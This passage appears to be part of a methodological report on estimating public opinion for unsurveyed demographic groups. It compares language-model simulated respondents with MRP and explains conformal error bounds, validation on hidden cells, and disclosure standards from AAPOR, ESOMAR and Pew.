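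If the survey reached nobody in the group, the analyst should use the same comparison on hidden cells to choose between the stronger kind of MRP and a combined model. The analyst should also score the average of all respondents as a baseline, because some methods did worse than that. A simulated panel should not be the fixed prior here, since the model would just return the panel's own figure.

When nobody has answered the question, there is no data to estimate $\gamma$ or a bias, so researchers have only the raw simulation. The money is then better spent on interviewing a few people, whoever the survey can reach. In Kim's data, the plain average of 50 real people's answers predicted a missing group as well as some 8,000 Gemini personas did, with an error of 13.7 points. MRP on the same 50 people lowered the error to 11.1 points.

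## Carrying a test result over to a group with no data

Kim could measure each method's error on a hidden group because members of that group had answered the survey. Someone who needs a figure for elderly Black atheists, but has interviewed none, must infer from such tests that the method's error for them is about as large as it was for the groups that could be checked. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, find the same reasoning in much research with simulated participants. Researchers show that a language model matches people in some cases and then rely on it in others. Proposed uses include studying small minorities, hard-to-reach groups, and past or future attitudes.

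Hullman and colleagues argue that a good match in the tested cases can't by itself guarantee one elsewhere. The inference also needs an assumption about how the tested groups relate to the untested one. Once an analyst states that assumption, they can find a limit on the error by counting.

### From tested errors to a bound

Suppose a method has predicted $m$ held-out cells, and the analyst knows the size of its error in each but not in the target cell. Carrying the test result over to the target assumes that all these errors, including the target's, are exchangeable. *Design-based conformal prediction* (Wieczorek, 2023) defines random quantities as exchangeable if shuffling their order leaves their joint probability distribution unchanged. Here, this means the analyst has no reason beforehand to expect the target's error to be larger or smaller than the rest.

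If so, the target's error is equally likely to take any rank among all $m+1$ errors. With 19 tested cells, it has a 1 in 20 chance of being the largest of the 20. There is therefore a 95% chance that it is no larger than the worst tested error. For any number of cells, the analyst sorts the tested errors from smallest to largest and takes the one at position

$$k = \lceil 0.95\,(m+1) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Ignoring ties, the target's error stays within this bound exactly when its rank is $k$ or lower, which has probability $k/(m+1)$, or at least 95%. This is the simplest form of conformal prediction, a family of methods that work with almost any predictive model. It doesn't require a good model or normally distributed errors. A bad method simply gets a wide bound.

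Suppose the 19 errors are 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 12, 15 and 22 points. Their average is 6.6, but the 95% bound is 22, so an estimate of 48% for the target cell becomes a range from 26% to 70%. At 80% certainty, the bound is the 16th error, 10 points, and the range is 38% to 58%. Reporting only the average error would make the estimate look far more precise than the test supports.

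| Tested cells | Position needed for 95% | Error that sets the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 15th | None |
| 19 | 19th | The largest |
| 39 | 38th | The second largest |
| 99 | 95th | The fifth largest |

A 95% bound requires at least 19 cells. Kim has 14, and the formula would need a 15th error. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the method then returns every possible answer, which for a percentage means 0 to 100%. The largest of the 14 errors supports a bound of at most 14/15, or 93%.

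Testing the same cells on more questions doesn't get around this limit. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018) covers grouped data, assuming that all the groups are drawn from one common distribution. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version that gives each of $K$ tested groups a weight of $1/(K+1)$, divided equally among its observations. The remaining $1/(K+1)$ goes to an infinite error that stands in for the new group. With 14 cells and errors on 100 questions for each, the analyst has 1,400 errors, but the infinite one still carries 6.7% of the weight. A 95% bound can leave out at most 5%, so it can't be finite.

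The tested errors also include the survey's own sampling noise, which usually makes the bound wider than the method's true errors warrant. Even without this noise, avoiding a model's assumptions makes the intervals less precise. *Conformal confidence intervals with an application to small area estimation* (Zhang and Tuoto, 2026) compared a conformal method with the Fay–Herriot model in simulations based on commuting in 164 Tuscan municipalities. The model's 95% intervals contained the true value between 86% and 99% of the time, depending on the simulated population. When the variance formula ignored the survey's design, coverage fell below 70%. The conformal intervals achieved their stated coverage in every population but were about 50% wider. They use each municipality's own answers, so they can't be calculated for an empty cell.

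### Why an unsurveyed group differs from the tested ones

Mallick and colleagues state two assumptions that a demographic cell with no data is likely to violate. The first is that nothing about the target group's identity sets it apart from the other groups. The second is that the number of observations in a group is unrelated to how its members answer. A cell usually has no respondents because its members are few, hard to find or unwilling to take part. Only cells with enough respondents can be tested, so the tested cells are mostly larger.

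Groups large enough to survey are also better documented. A language model has probably been trained on far more text about Black Protestants than about elderly Black atheists, and its training data may include published survey results for the larger group. Hullman and colleagues warn that if the tested cases appear in the training data and the new ones don't, we shouldn't expect the same accuracy on both. Researchers seldom check whether accuracy carries over to new cases. In a review that Hullman and colleagues cite, only one of 53 studies comparing language models with people tested predictions on new scenarios.

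The tested cells also differ from the target in recruitment, since their members agreed to join a panel and could answer in the languages it offered. If the target's members are missing because they distrust pollsters, that distrust may affect their opinions too. A method could then predict panel members' opinions well in every tested cell and still be wrong about the target. Finally, people often ask about a group because they suspect it is unusual.

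Modest differences between the target and the tested cells weaken the bound. Suppose errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, and the target's error is typically one and a half times as large as those of the 19 tested cells. The largest tested error will then cover the target's error 83% of the time instead of 95%. If the target's error is typically twice as large, coverage falls to 70%. The analyst can't detect either problem from the tested errors, which look the same in all three cases.

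A method can also be tested on one kind of extrapolation and applied to another. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to extrapolate from people who took school and reasoning tests to the whole world's population. The study checks this method by predicting a full sample's results from those of a subgroup, and the best prompts had low errors. But everyone in the full sample had taken the test, while much of the world's population never attended the kind of school where researchers give it. The study concerns abilities, not opinions, but a survey analyst does the same thing when they test a method on panel members and then apply it to people outside the panel.

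Choosing the test cases at random can make the assumption true by design. Hullman and colleagues describe researchers who list every case and randomly select which ones to test on people. A pollster could do this with demographic cells by listing 200 small ones, drawing 20 at random and spending the whole interviewing budget on those. The bound would then apply to the other 180, even if the language model had memorised some of the answers. This works only if the pollster can interview every cell drawn, because dropping those that prove impossible to recruit would again leave the hardest-to-reach groups outside the guarantee.

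### Tests that come closer to the real gap

Most analysts work with an existing survey, so they can't choose cells at random, but they can still make the test harder. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) evaluates simulated answers only for the profiles of people who responded, so it doesn't test unobserved combinations. Kim went further by hiding cells, but only one at a time. This imitates a single gap in a full table, which is too easy a test for a survey like Pew's, where more than half of the 21,600 combinations are empty.

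Hiding several related cells together imitates a larger gap in the data. If a survey lacks elderly atheists in three ethnic groups, the analyst could hide middle-aged atheists in the same three groups and predict all of them at once. If the error rises steeply as the analyst hides more cells, say from 5 points with one hidden to 12 with three, the method was relying on data from closely related cells that the real target doesn't have, and 12 is the more relevant figure.

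The analyst can also hide every cell that contains a given attribute, for example by removing all atheists. An ordinary MRP model then has no data on atheists and assigns them the average effect of the other religious groups. If the model fails this test, its errors are usually in the same direction. For example, if it predicts about 50% support in every atheist cell and the real figures run from 65% to 75%, it has missed a general effect of atheism. This test is harsher than necessary when the survey includes atheists outside the target group, but it is the right one when the survey reached no atheists.

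Hiding survey answers in either test doesn't change the estimates from plain persona prompting, which uses none. It does affect a correction learned from real answers, or an MRP model that uses simulated answers as a predictor. If a correction works only while other atheists remain in the data, it has probably learned the language model's error about atheists and won't help where no atheists responded.

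Another approach is to sort the held-out cells by their share of the population and, after removing sampling noise from the errors, check whether error grows as the cells shrink. Suppose the typical error is 5 points in cells with 3% of adults, 6 points in cells with 1% and 7 points in cells with 0.3%. Each roughly threefold drop in size adds a point, so extending the trend to a target with 0.03% of adults gives about 9 points. If error rises this way, the average error across the tested cells is too low for the target. A sudden jump among the smallest cells is more worrying, because it suggests that even the extrapolated figure is too low, and error could jump again in groups too small to test.

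If there is money for some new interviews, the best test is to try the method on the groups most similar to the target that a survey can reach. For elderly Black atheists, these might be Black atheists in their fifties, elderly white atheists, and elderly Black adults who have no religion but don't call themselves atheists. The analyst should name these groups before seeing their answers. If the method's estimates are about 10 points too low for all three, its estimate for the target is probably too low as well, and raising it is reasonable. If the method is 10 points too low for one group and 10 too high for another, the analyst has no basis for choosing a correction. The estimates for Black Republicans, which ranged from 30% to 42%, had the same problem. Small errors in all three groups would be encouraging but wouldn't support a strong formal claim. Even if the three groups were exchangeable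 with the target, the target's error would be larger than all three of theirs 25% of the time.

These tests can expose a method that extrapolates badly, but they can't detect an interaction that exists only in the target cell. If elderly Black atheists hold a view that neither younger Black atheists nor elderly white atheists share, a method could pass every test and still miss it.

### Why 95% on average may mean 0% for one group

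Huang, Wu and Wang (2025) already set intervals for simulated surveys in this way in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, but across questions instead of groups. Generating more simulated answers narrows an interval around the wrong value, so they choose how many to use. For each past question with real answers, they build an interval from the first $k$ simulated answers, widen it slightly, and check whether it contains the real average. They then pick the largest $k$ for which the intervals at that size and every smaller size miss the real average on few enough questions, and use that many simulated answers for a new question.

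For a 95% interval, the method allows misses on only 2.5% of past questions, rather than 5%, because the observed misses could be about half the real ones. The survey average is noisy, so when an interval misses the true value, the survey average has only about an even chance of being on the opposite side of the true value from the interval, where the analyst would certainly count a miss.

Huang and colleagues tested eight language models on 385 questions from Pew's panel. They repeatedly used three-fifths of the questions to choose how many simulated answers to include, then checked the resulting intervals on the rest. The intervals had roughly their nominal coverage. The best model, GPT-4o, provided about as much information as 58 real respondents, who would give a margin of error of about 13 points on an evenly split yes-or-no question. On school mathematics questions, where the models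 simulated pupils, none provided much more information than 20 real pupils would. A margin of error based on 10,000 simulated people would therefore be far too small. The mathematical guarantee is weaker than these test results, since with 231 past questions it ensures only about 86% coverage for a nominal 95% interval.

Lin, Wang and Iyengar (2025), in *Model-Free Assessment of Simulator Fidelity via Quantile Curves*, estimate the whole range of a simulator's errors across questions, including the worst ones. On 235 questions from the World Values Survey, all four language models they tested did better than random answering on more than 80% of questions but did poorly on the hardest ones. The main concern for an unsurveyed group is that it may differ from the tested cases, and Lin and colleagues note that their method doesn't yet cover such a shift.

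Huang and colleagues assume that the past and new questions are random draws from the same pool, and they estimate the opinion of the whole American population. They guarantee average-case coverage, meaning that over many new questions from that pool, about 95% of the intervals will contain the truth. For any particular question, the chance that the interval is right may be higher or lower than 95%, given what we know about that question. The guarantee also doesn't cover Black Republicans, because a model can be accurate about the country and wrong about them on every question.

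An analyst could apply the same procedure to demographic cells instead of questions, but it would still guarantee only average coverage across the cells. Zhang and Tuoto illustrate this with the values 1, 2 and 1,000. If the range for each value is calculated from the other two, the ranges for 1 and 2 always contain their values and the range for 1,000 never does. Coverage is two-thirds, the guaranteed rate. Similarly, a method could produce correct intervals for 190 of 200 cells and wrong ones for the ten that contain Black Republicans. Its average coverage would be 95%, even though every interval for Black Republicans was wrong. Wieczorek gives the same warning about rare but important subpopulations.

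Repeated measurements of the same case allow somewhat more protection. Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, use them to construct prediction sets that limit how far misses can concentrate in particular cases, though the sets become wider when the underlying model fits badly. The method also requires new cases to resemble the old ones, so it doesn't help with a group that differs from every tested cell.

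### Groups with no living members

If nobody alive has a given combination of attributes, there is no true share for the conformal bound to cover, and no observation could confirm or refute an estimate. The analyst can check only whether the estimate is consistent with the model's assumptions. For example, an additive estimate should equal the sum of the separate effects, and a persona estimate shouldn't change when the attributes appear in a different order. If MRP and a language model give similar estimates, that may only mean that both treat the group as a mixture of its parent groups.

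Such a number can still be useful if the analyst presents it as a counterfactual. A statement like "if the effects of age, faith and region were the same here as elsewhere, 30% of such people would support the policy" is about the model and the groups it was fitted to, and readers can dispute its premises. The number could also serve as a prior for a group that may exist later, such as the first speakers of a rare language to settle in a county.

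The objection is that a list of attributes doesn't specify one counterfactual. A county with no elderly members of a small faith could acquire some through migration, through conversion or because younger members grow old there. These groups would have different histories and probably different opinions, although a survey would put them all in the same cell. A language model asked what such people would think "if there were any" will still give a percentage, but the prompt doesn't specify which of these groups the percentage describes.

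The objection is less damaging to a prior, because real answers eventually replace it. Suppose the prior is 30% and eight of the first ten newcomers support the policy. If 30% were right, eight or more supporters among ten randomly chosen newcomers would turn up less than once in 600 samples, so the analyst would have good reason to abandon the prior. The earlier counterfactual could still have been true, since opinion may have changed and the newcomers arrived by one particular route. By then, the analyst could also fit a new model to current answers from related groups, which would usually be a better starting point than an estimate made years earlier. Calculating the estimate in advance is therefore mostly useful for planning for a group's arrival, provided the estimate includes the assumed route.

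## Deciding whether to publish or use an estimate

An estimate for a group that nobody interviewed can be worth using if a mistake would do little harm and somebody would notice it. The person who approves the estimate therefore needs to know how the analyst produced it and what would happen if it were wrong.

### What a wrong answer costs

Using simulated respondents to help draft a questionnaire carries the least risk. In *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, a report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) suggest using them to find ambiguous wording, excessive length and faulty rules for skipping questions. A researcher can check each problem by reading the questionnaire, so this use needs hardly any evidence that the simulation is accurate. Models are especially limited on marginalized groups and culturally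 specific concepts, so they can still miss wording that a small group finds confusing or insulting, and a few real members of the group should read the draft too.

Simulated respondents might also help pollsters decide which groups to oversample. If a simulation wrongly marks a group as unusual, the pollster wastes some interviews, but those interviews correct the mistake. If it wrongly marks a group as typical, the mistake goes uncorrected because nobody interviews the group. Pollsters should therefore use simulations only to add groups to the oversampling list. They should also check, among groups with survey data, whether those the simulation marked as unusual differed more from MRP's predictions than the others did.

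A public description of a group needs much stronger evidence, because readers can't check it and a wrong figure can reinforce a stereotype. The method should have predicted similar held-out cells more accurately than the additive combination of real results and MRP. Uncorrected persona estimates fell far short of this standard in tests by Kim and by Rennard and Xypolopoulos. Rothschild and colleagues warn that the risk grows when simulated answers are used for groups that are sparse or absent in the human data.

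Before using an estimate to decide on spending or policy, an official should work out which value would change the decision. Suppose a health department will fund an outreach programme in any group where fewer than half the members plan to get a vaccine. If the estimate is 45% with a range of 29% to 61%, the true figure could be on either side of half, so the department should interview some members first. An estimate of 20% with an equally wide range supports funding, provided the range is believable, because the whole range is below half. Even then, a large or irreversible commitment should wait for real answers, because the range for an unsurveyed group depends on an assumption that nobody has checked. Pew's minimum for publication (100 interviews and an effective sample of 50) is a sensible one to use.

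### When parties may use simulated focus groups

Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026), in *Fake Plastic Voters*, apply similar reasoning to political parties' focus groups, starting with the group's purpose. If a party wants to learn how voters form and justify their views in conversation, they say it needs a human group whatever the stakes, because simulated participants tend to agree too readily, drift out of character and lose minority views. If the party only wants to compare messages, the choice depends on the stakes and on how much real data the simulation uses.

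| Stakes | Example | What Novelli and colleagues accept for comparing messages |
|---|---|---|
| Internal learning only | Making a rough shortlist | Personas from a prompt, with or without real data |
| Limited and fairly reversible | Scheduling, drafting an FAQ | Personas built on real data, preferably checked with people |
| High | Paid advertising, targeting voters | Simulation checked with people, and only to choose what to test next |

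In one invented example, a simulation ranks message A first of three, but live groups of swing voters respond most strongly to message B, so the party chooses B. The simulation saves money by eliminating message C, but relying on it alone would have led the party to choose the wrong message.

The scheme's weakness is that it grades simulations by their input data rather than their demonstrated accuracy. More data does not necessarily make averages more accurate, as Peng and colleagues found with their twins. A party should therefore ask for test results at every level of risk.

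Novelli and colleagues also worry that a party faction could commission simulations until one gave the result it wanted, so they recommend that the people who commission a simulation not be the ones who interpret it. They expect strategists under time pressure to choose simulations because they are faster than focus groups, and after several campaigns the party may have few people left who can run a real focus group well.

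### What the professional bodies require

*The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices*, which AAPOR's members amended in June 2026, defines respondents as human beings and requires researchers to identify any AI-generated cases. Researchers may not call such data a "poll" or a "survey". If a study mixes human and simulated responses, researchers must report the number of human responses and make clear that not all participants were human.

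ESOMAR, a worldwide association of market researchers, shares a code with the International Chamber of Commerce. The code requires researchers to tell clients about any synthetic data or personas and the extent of human oversight (ICC/ESOMAR, 2025). They must tell the public the same facts when AI or synthetic data played a significant role. They must also be open about gaps in how well the data represent the target group. More than 60 associations recognise the code, and Advanced Television's *MRSI adopts global ICC/ESOMAR 2025 Code* (2025) reports that India's Market Research Society has adopted the new version.

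Neither code bans simulation or sets a standard of accuracy, so compliance shows only that researchers were open about their method.

In Pew Research Center's *Q&A* (2026), Courtney Kennedy, its vice president of methods and innovation, says the organisation experiments with simulated respondents but doesn't report public opinion from them. Kennedy accepts that AI may come to imitate people's answers more accurately, but argues that the point of polling is to ask real people. The poll-averaging site 50+1 leaves out simulated polls because its models can't estimate how much information those polls contain.

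### What to disclose with a small-group estimate

The reader of a figure for one small group needs several facts that AAPOR's code doesn't require at publication.

| Fact | Treatment in AAPOR's code |
|---|---|
| How AI generated the answers, and whether researchers validated them | Required at publication |
| Number of real respondents in the cell | Required within 30 days of a request |
| The prompt | Required at publication if it counts as an instruction to a chatbot |
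| Model version and date of use | Not named for simulated respondents, but Rothschild and colleagues recommend both |
| Error on held-out cells | Not named |
| Whether the method beat simple baselines | Not named |
| Interval and the assumption behind it | Rules only for samples of people |

An estimate should be published with the number of real respondents in the cell, since that number may be zero. The number of simulated respondents is better left out. Rothschild and colleagues advise against reporting it because AI answers aren't independent of each other and the count depends on technical details.

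In their model statement for a fully simulated study, Rothschild and colleagues write that a margin of error "cannot be produced from synthetic responses". That is correct for the usual margin, but an analyst who has tested the method on real groups can give a range based on those errors. With invented figures, a full disclosure might read:

> We estimate that 45% of Black Republicans support the policy. We interviewed none of them. The estimate comes from a statistical model fitted to 10,000 other adults' answers, collected in May 2026, with a language model's simulated answers as one predictor. The appendix gives the language model's version, the date we used it and the full prompt. To test the method, we hid the survey answers of 39 other groups, one group at a time, and predicted each group's support. The average error was 5 points. It was 6 points without the simulated answers, 7 when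 we added up the separate effects of each attribute, and 13 when we used the national average for every group. If large errors are as likely for Black Republicans as for those groups, there is at least a 95% chance that true support is between 29% and 61%. The error may well be larger, because groups that surveys miss often differ from those they reach.

This takes more space than a percentage in a chart, but the estimate should not appear without it.

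### Measurement or forecast

The wording matters because an estimate for an unsurveyed group is a different kind of claim from an ordinary poll result. Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, asks whether polls are measurements or forecasts. A measurement must refer to something real that researchers can quantify. A forecast predicts a future outcome, such as a count of ballots. Recht doesn't object to forecasting an election from a model without talking to anyone, and calls language models excellent at prediction, citing new work in which they predicted the results of randomized trials. But Recht doesn't accept that a good prediction measures what people think, and doubts that researchers have a satisfactory account of what ordinary polls measure.

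The second doubt matters less if the target is only how a group would answer an interviewer today. Those answers may reveal little about what people deeply believe, but a survey can measure them. The answers of thirty Black Republicans are then an imprecise measurement of the target. With no respondents, MRP and a language model both forecast what such a survey would find.

Partial pooling falls in between: the earlier estimate from thirty respondents was about a quarter measurement and three-quarters forecast.

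An estimate for an unsurveyed group usually can't be checked against a later result, as an election forecast can, because nobody plans to survey the group. The publisher can offer only the method's record on other groups. If nobody asked any Black Republicans, it is accurate to write "We estimate that Black Republicans would say" but false to write "Black Republicans say." The accurate wording also lets readers know to ask how reliable the method is.

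### Whether a group should speak for itself

Better forecasts wouldn't fully answer the objection that Agnew, Bergman and colleagues raise in *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (2024). They reviewed 16 proposals, including three commercial products, for replacing human participants with AI. Fourteen were motivated partly by speed or scale, and eight by the hope of more diverse data. They argue that replacing people defeats the purpose of diversity, because participants lose representation of their interests and power over the work, and researchers lose the understanding that comes from dealing with them. For example, a simulated Black Republican's complaint about a badly framed question wouldn't count as a complaint from the group.

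The main reply is that leaving a group out of the data also harms it. The sparse figures on Black women in *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters* are one example. A government with no figure for a group may plan as if its members were average. According to an essay from Harvard's Ash Center, one advantage of AI polling is that it can generate more data from populations too small to measure well. Arif Khan and colleagues, who are otherwise critical, acknowledge ethical benefits where taking part in research could hurt people.

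This reply supports having some estimate, but not necessarily a simulated one. MRP fills the same gap using real people's answers, and has so far had smaller errors. A bad estimate can also do more harm than a blank, because a blank shows that someone still needs to survey the group. Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies political campaigns, told Karpas that she fears leaders will learn what the public thinks from AI and then reflect it back to the public. A small group with few public voices would find it hard to correct a mistaken account of its opinions.

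MRP also assigns opinions to people nobody asked, so part of the objection applies equally to it. If no elderly Black atheists responded to the survey, they had no more influence on the MRP estimate than on a chatbot's, and the analyst learned nothing from them directly.

An MRP estimate uses real people's answers and changes if members of the group answer the next survey, whereas a plain persona estimate does neither. This makes MRP estimates easier to challenge, although few members of any group will read the regression formula.

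Even a good survey lets a few people speak for many, but random sampling gives nearly every member of the group a chance of being asked. The objection is therefore strongest when an organisation could afford to ask the group but uses either kind of estimate to avoid doing so.

### What 50 or 100 interviews buy

A targeted survey of 50 to 100 members is often the realistic alternative. The table assumes that MRP predicts 48% support and that groups typically differ from such predictions by 5 points. The last column shows how often the survey would find a statistically significant difference if true support in this group were 62%.

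| Interviews | Margin of error from interviews alone | Typical error when combined with MRP | Chance of detecting the 14-point difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None available | 5.0 points | 0% |
| 50 | 13.9 points | 4.1 points | 51% |
| 100 | 9.8 points | 3.5 points | 81% |

(These figures assume random samples with equal weights. If weighting cost as much precision as it did for Black Republicans in Pew's religion survey, 100 interviews would be worth about 60.)

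For a group that fits the general pattern, 100 interviews reduce the typical error by only 1.5 points. They are mainly useful for revealing a group that doesn't fit, which no test on other groups can do. The people interviewed can also answer dozens of other questions and explain their answers, and their responses provide a direct check on any simulation.

The cost of surveying a small group depends mostly on finding its members. Pew pays its panel members an average of $11 per survey, so 100 respondents already identified in a panel would receive about $1,100, on top of the cost of recruiting and maintaining the panel. If no panel has enough members of a group that makes up 0.6% of adults, a pollster would have to screen about 16,700 people to find 100. Kim and Cho's simulated panel of about 8,000 personas cost $25.

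Rothschild and colleagues note that ordinary online panels are still fairly cheap, so simulation saves the most money on groups that are expensive to reach. They suspect that simulation is also least accurate for these groups. They give no data to support this, and the evidence on rare demographic combinations is mixed, but a buyer drawn by the savings should ask for a test on groups that were just as hard to reach.
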